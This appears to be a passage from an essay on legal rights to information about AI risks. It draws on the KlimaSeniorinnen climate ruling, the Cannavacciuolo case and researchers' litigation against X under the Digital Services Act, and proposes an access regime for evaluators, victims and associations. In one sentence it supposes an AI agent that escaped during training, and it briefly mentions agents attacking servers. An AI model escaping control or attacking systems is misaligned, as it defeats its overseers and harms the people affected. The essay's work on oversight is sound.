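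On 9 April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights held that people have a right to effective protection by the state from the serious effects of climate change on their lives and health. According to the headnote of *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the court applied different tests to individuals and associations. An individual had to show that climate change exposed her to particularly intense harm and that she had a pressing need for protection of her own. None of the four women who applied met that test. An association had to be lawfully established, exist to defend people against such threats, and be genuinely qualified to represent them. The applicant association, which had more than 2,000 members, qualified without having to show that any member could have brought the case alone.

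This looks much like Raz's third condition, that no single person's interest is enough. But the court didn't recognise a collective right. The rights still belonged to individuals, and the association acted on their behalf. Under the judgment, holding a right is therefore separate from having the power to enforce it. A scattered public doesn't need an office or a vote to have someone go to court for it. This removes one practical objection to collective rights, but it doesn't show that they exist.

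*Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* welcomes the opening for associations but argues that the judgment effectively shuts individuals out. Nine months later, in *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy*, the court let individuals proceed but dismissed the associations' applications, according to ClientEarth's *Victim or not*. That case concerned decades of illegal dumping and burning of waste in a part of Campania where about 2.9 million people live.

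The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because people in Campania could point to poisoned land near their homes, whereas everyone shares the climate. An AI failure that endangered one hospital's patients would be more like the Campania case, and a near miss that could have happened anywhere more like climate change. However, the court based its rule for associations on the special features of climate change, so it might not extend the rule to AI. Applicants would also have to sue a state for failing to control a developer, since the court doesn't hear cases against companies.

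The women won, but the court left Switzerland to choose its own climate measures. In June 2024, both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

### Researchers against X

The EU's Digital Services Act is closer to AI because it puts the duty on private companies. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. Article 40 makes these services give data to researchers who are independent of commercial interests, protect the data properly, and study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections. There are two routes:

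- Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service. Researchers apply to the company, which decides whether they qualify.
- Article 40(4) covers internal data. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which vets them. This route fully opened only in October 2025.

X, Elon Musk's social network, handled the first route badly. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the European Commission's findings. For the first five months, X had no process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. It would ask applicants for more information on one point and then reject them on another. Three part-time employees assessed all the applications. Anyone could buy equivalent data from X for $5,000 a month, so it is hard to believe that the data were too sensitive for researchers.

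The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023 and fined X 120 million euros two years later, including 40 million for failures on researchers' access. X appealed in February 2026, alleging "grave procedural errors" and prosecutorial bias, according to Newsmax's *Musk's X Challenges EU Fine in First DSA Court Appeal* (2026). In July, the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave it six months to do so. A board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). A researcher relying on the Commission could therefore have waited just over three years, from December 2023 until January 2027.

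Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, wanted to study foreign interference before Hungary's election on 12 April 2026. It sued X after the company refused its request for data. On 17 February, Berlin's higher regional court ordered X to provide public data without quotas until the end of June. Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026) quotes a court spokesperson as saying that the ruling took immediate effect.

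X argued that only individual people could be researchers and that this organisation was an activist group. The court rejected both arguments. It also treated the refusal of data as a civil wrong, which let the organisation sue at home instead of in Ireland, where X is registered and lawsuits are expensive. Most importantly, it held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right of their own. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, believe this is the first court to recognise such a right. They work for the organisation and for a legal non-profit that supported its case, so they have reason to emphasise the victory, but they acknowledge that another German court could decide differently. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, writes that EU case law hasn't yet settled whether private parties can enforce the Act.

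Luck and experience also mattered. Heise online's *Data access for researchers* reports that an earlier case by the same organisation failed because it had waited too long, although the judges accepted that it could rely on the Act. For the Hungarian project, the organisation gave X strict deadlines from the start.

This case is the best evidence against the redundancy objection, because the law was the same in both proceedings and the regulator was active. The researchers got an order in time because they didn't depend on the regulator's timetable. A critic can still treat their right as an enforcement tool that the EU created for policy reasons, and that may well be how it came about. The case shows that a legal claim can add something to regulation, but it leaves open whether the claim rested on a moral right.

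Article 40 is also beginning to cover AI. On 31 August 2026, the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first chatbot to fall under these rules, and gave it four months to comply (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The public-data route will probably be of little use, because most chatbot conversations are private. The internal-data route looks more promising, for example for a researcher studying how often ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice. Neither route is designed for testing an unreleased model or investigating an agent that escaped during training.

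### What could an AI law borrow?

A law could give different people different claims, since few of those with a stake in an incident need to see everything about it. One possible arrangement, which no country has adopted, would be:

| Who may ask | What for | Who hears a refusal | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Summaries of serious incidents, and a list of the kinds of records that exist | An information commissioner, then a court | Publication |
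| Accredited evaluators | The model, staff and logs they need for a stated question | A specialist tribunal, within days | Access before release |
| People or organisations harmed | The record of what happened to them | An ordinary court | The record, and compensation |
| Qualified associations | Enforcement, if the regulator does nothing | A court | An order to the developer or the regulator |

**Requests.** Under the first row, as under Aarhus, people wouldn't have to give a reason for their request. They would normally apply to the authority that already receives incident reports, so a developer wouldn't have to answer thousands of letters. The list of records matters because people can't request a log they don't know exists. Large platforms have to publish catalogues of their internal data for this reason, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*. An AI catalogue could mention that a developer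 is using an unreleased model internally without describing the model's design.

The evaluators in the second row would apply to a regulator for accreditation, as researchers do for access to internal platform data. X's record is a strong argument against letting a developer decide who qualifies. Accreditation would also keep out rivals that only wanted to see a new product.

A developer that refuses a request should again have to justify the refusal, and the tribunal has to rule quickly. If the tribunal took two months and the model came out in ten days, the ruling would come too late to allow testing before release. The law could bar the developer from releasing the model until the tribunal had ruled, but then a careless or hostile evaluator could hold up a useful product. A compromise would be a pause of at most ten days, after which the developer could release the model unless the tribunal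 had ordered otherwise. Evaluators who repeatedly made baseless requests could lose their accreditation.

Holznagel (2025), a judge at the Berlin court, argues that breaches of some duties under the Digital Services Act can lead to damages as well as an order to perform. Damages work well for someone whose server an agent has attacked, but badly for the general public. A person who has lost 50 cents through a developer's silence won't pay a $50 court fee to recover it. An association could claim the whole $5 million for ten million people, but the money would cost a lot to distribute. Damages also wouldn't tell anyone what went wrong, whereas an order to disclose would.

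Fines remain useful as a deterrent, provided they are large enough to make up for the refusals that a regulator never catches.

Even under a court order to provide its records, a developer could comply and still leave out the revealing ones. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Luka Bekavac and Alice Palmieri, 2026) compares what users saw on Instagram and TikTok during two elections with what those companies' research tools returned. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of the posts users had seen, and TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends with a post. The researchers could discover this only because they had collected the same posts independently. An AI evaluator needs a similar check, such as choosing a random sample of logs herself.

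### Can a representative be trusted?

Everyone in the table except the victims would be acting at least partly for other people, and the public could do little if they did it badly.

Evaluators chosen by the developer are the most obvious concern. Under the Digital Services Act, large platforms hire their own auditors. Bekavac and Palmieri say that X received the only critical report in the first round of audits and then switched to another firm. Payment doesn't guarantee a good result, though. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

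Letting developers choose their evaluators does harm even if every evaluator is honest, because a developer can pick one likely to give a flattering report. Suppose four evaluators use different methods, which catch 80%, 70%, 60% and 30% of serious flaws. A developer that knows these rates can pick the evaluator that catches 30%, while a regulator that assigned evaluators at random would catch 60% on average. The regulator could assign evaluators from an approved list and pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to, which would also meet Anthropic's preference for pooled funding.

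Associations need some checks as well. A group that developers secretly fund could bring a weak case, lose it or settle for little, and leave the public worse off than if nobody had sued. Courts could require associations to disclose their funding. They could also review any settlement before approving it, and let other groups bring the same complaint if the first one handled it badly. Honest groups may also need protection. Alvarado Rincón and her co-authors report that a committee of the US House of Representatives published the names of European disinformation researchers, and that some people and organisations involved in enforcing the Act are under American sanctions.

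Governments have the best claim to speak for large numbers of people, since many were elected, but they also want their own companies to win. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's case against the European fine. American officials say that the Act threatens free speech, and some no doubt believe it. Still, an American who wanted independent research on X would have found her government on the other side of the case. Few of the frontier developers that the Commission regulates employ European voters, so it may give too little weight to the cost to those companies.

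People in countries without a frontier developer are in an even weaker position. Aarhus forbids discrimination by citizenship or place of residence, so a Kenyan can ask a French authority for environmental information. The Commission likewise told X that it can't reject researchers for being outside the EU. But the research has to concern risks inside the EU, so a Kenyan researcher could use Article 40 to study how X affects an election in Hungary, but not one in Kenya. An AI law with the same limit would leave out many of the people a collective right is supposed to serve.

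### Speaking for humanity and for people not yet born

Nobody has ever been elected to represent humanity, and future people can't choose a representative. Courts have sometimes let others speak for future people. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Supreme Court of the Philippines allowed a group of children to challenge logging licences on behalf of their own and future generations. The Aarhus Convention mentions future generations, but only living people can use its procedures.

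A person can have the authority to represent people who never authorised him. A baby doesn't appoint her guardian, for example. His authority comes from serving her interests under supervision, and a court can remove him if he spends her money on himself. One could appoint a guardian for future people in the same way, require him to publish his reasons, and let a court dismiss him.

People know roughly what is good for a baby, but they disagree deeply about what is good for the people of 2150. One guardian might try to stop the development of more powerful AI because an accident could prevent those people from existing. Another might try to speed it up because AI could cure diseases that would otherwise kill them. Both could sincerely claim to represent the same billions of people, who could not be asked which guardian was right.

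A guardian with a narrow job avoids most of this disagreement. Whichever view of AI proves correct, people will be better able to act on it if someone independent has tested the most capable models and kept a reliable record of their failures. A guardian claims much less authority by asking a court to enforce such a test than by asking it to halt a company's research. The guardian could also insist that developers preserve incident records that are too dangerous to publish now, so that the records still exist in 50 years for people who can read them safely.
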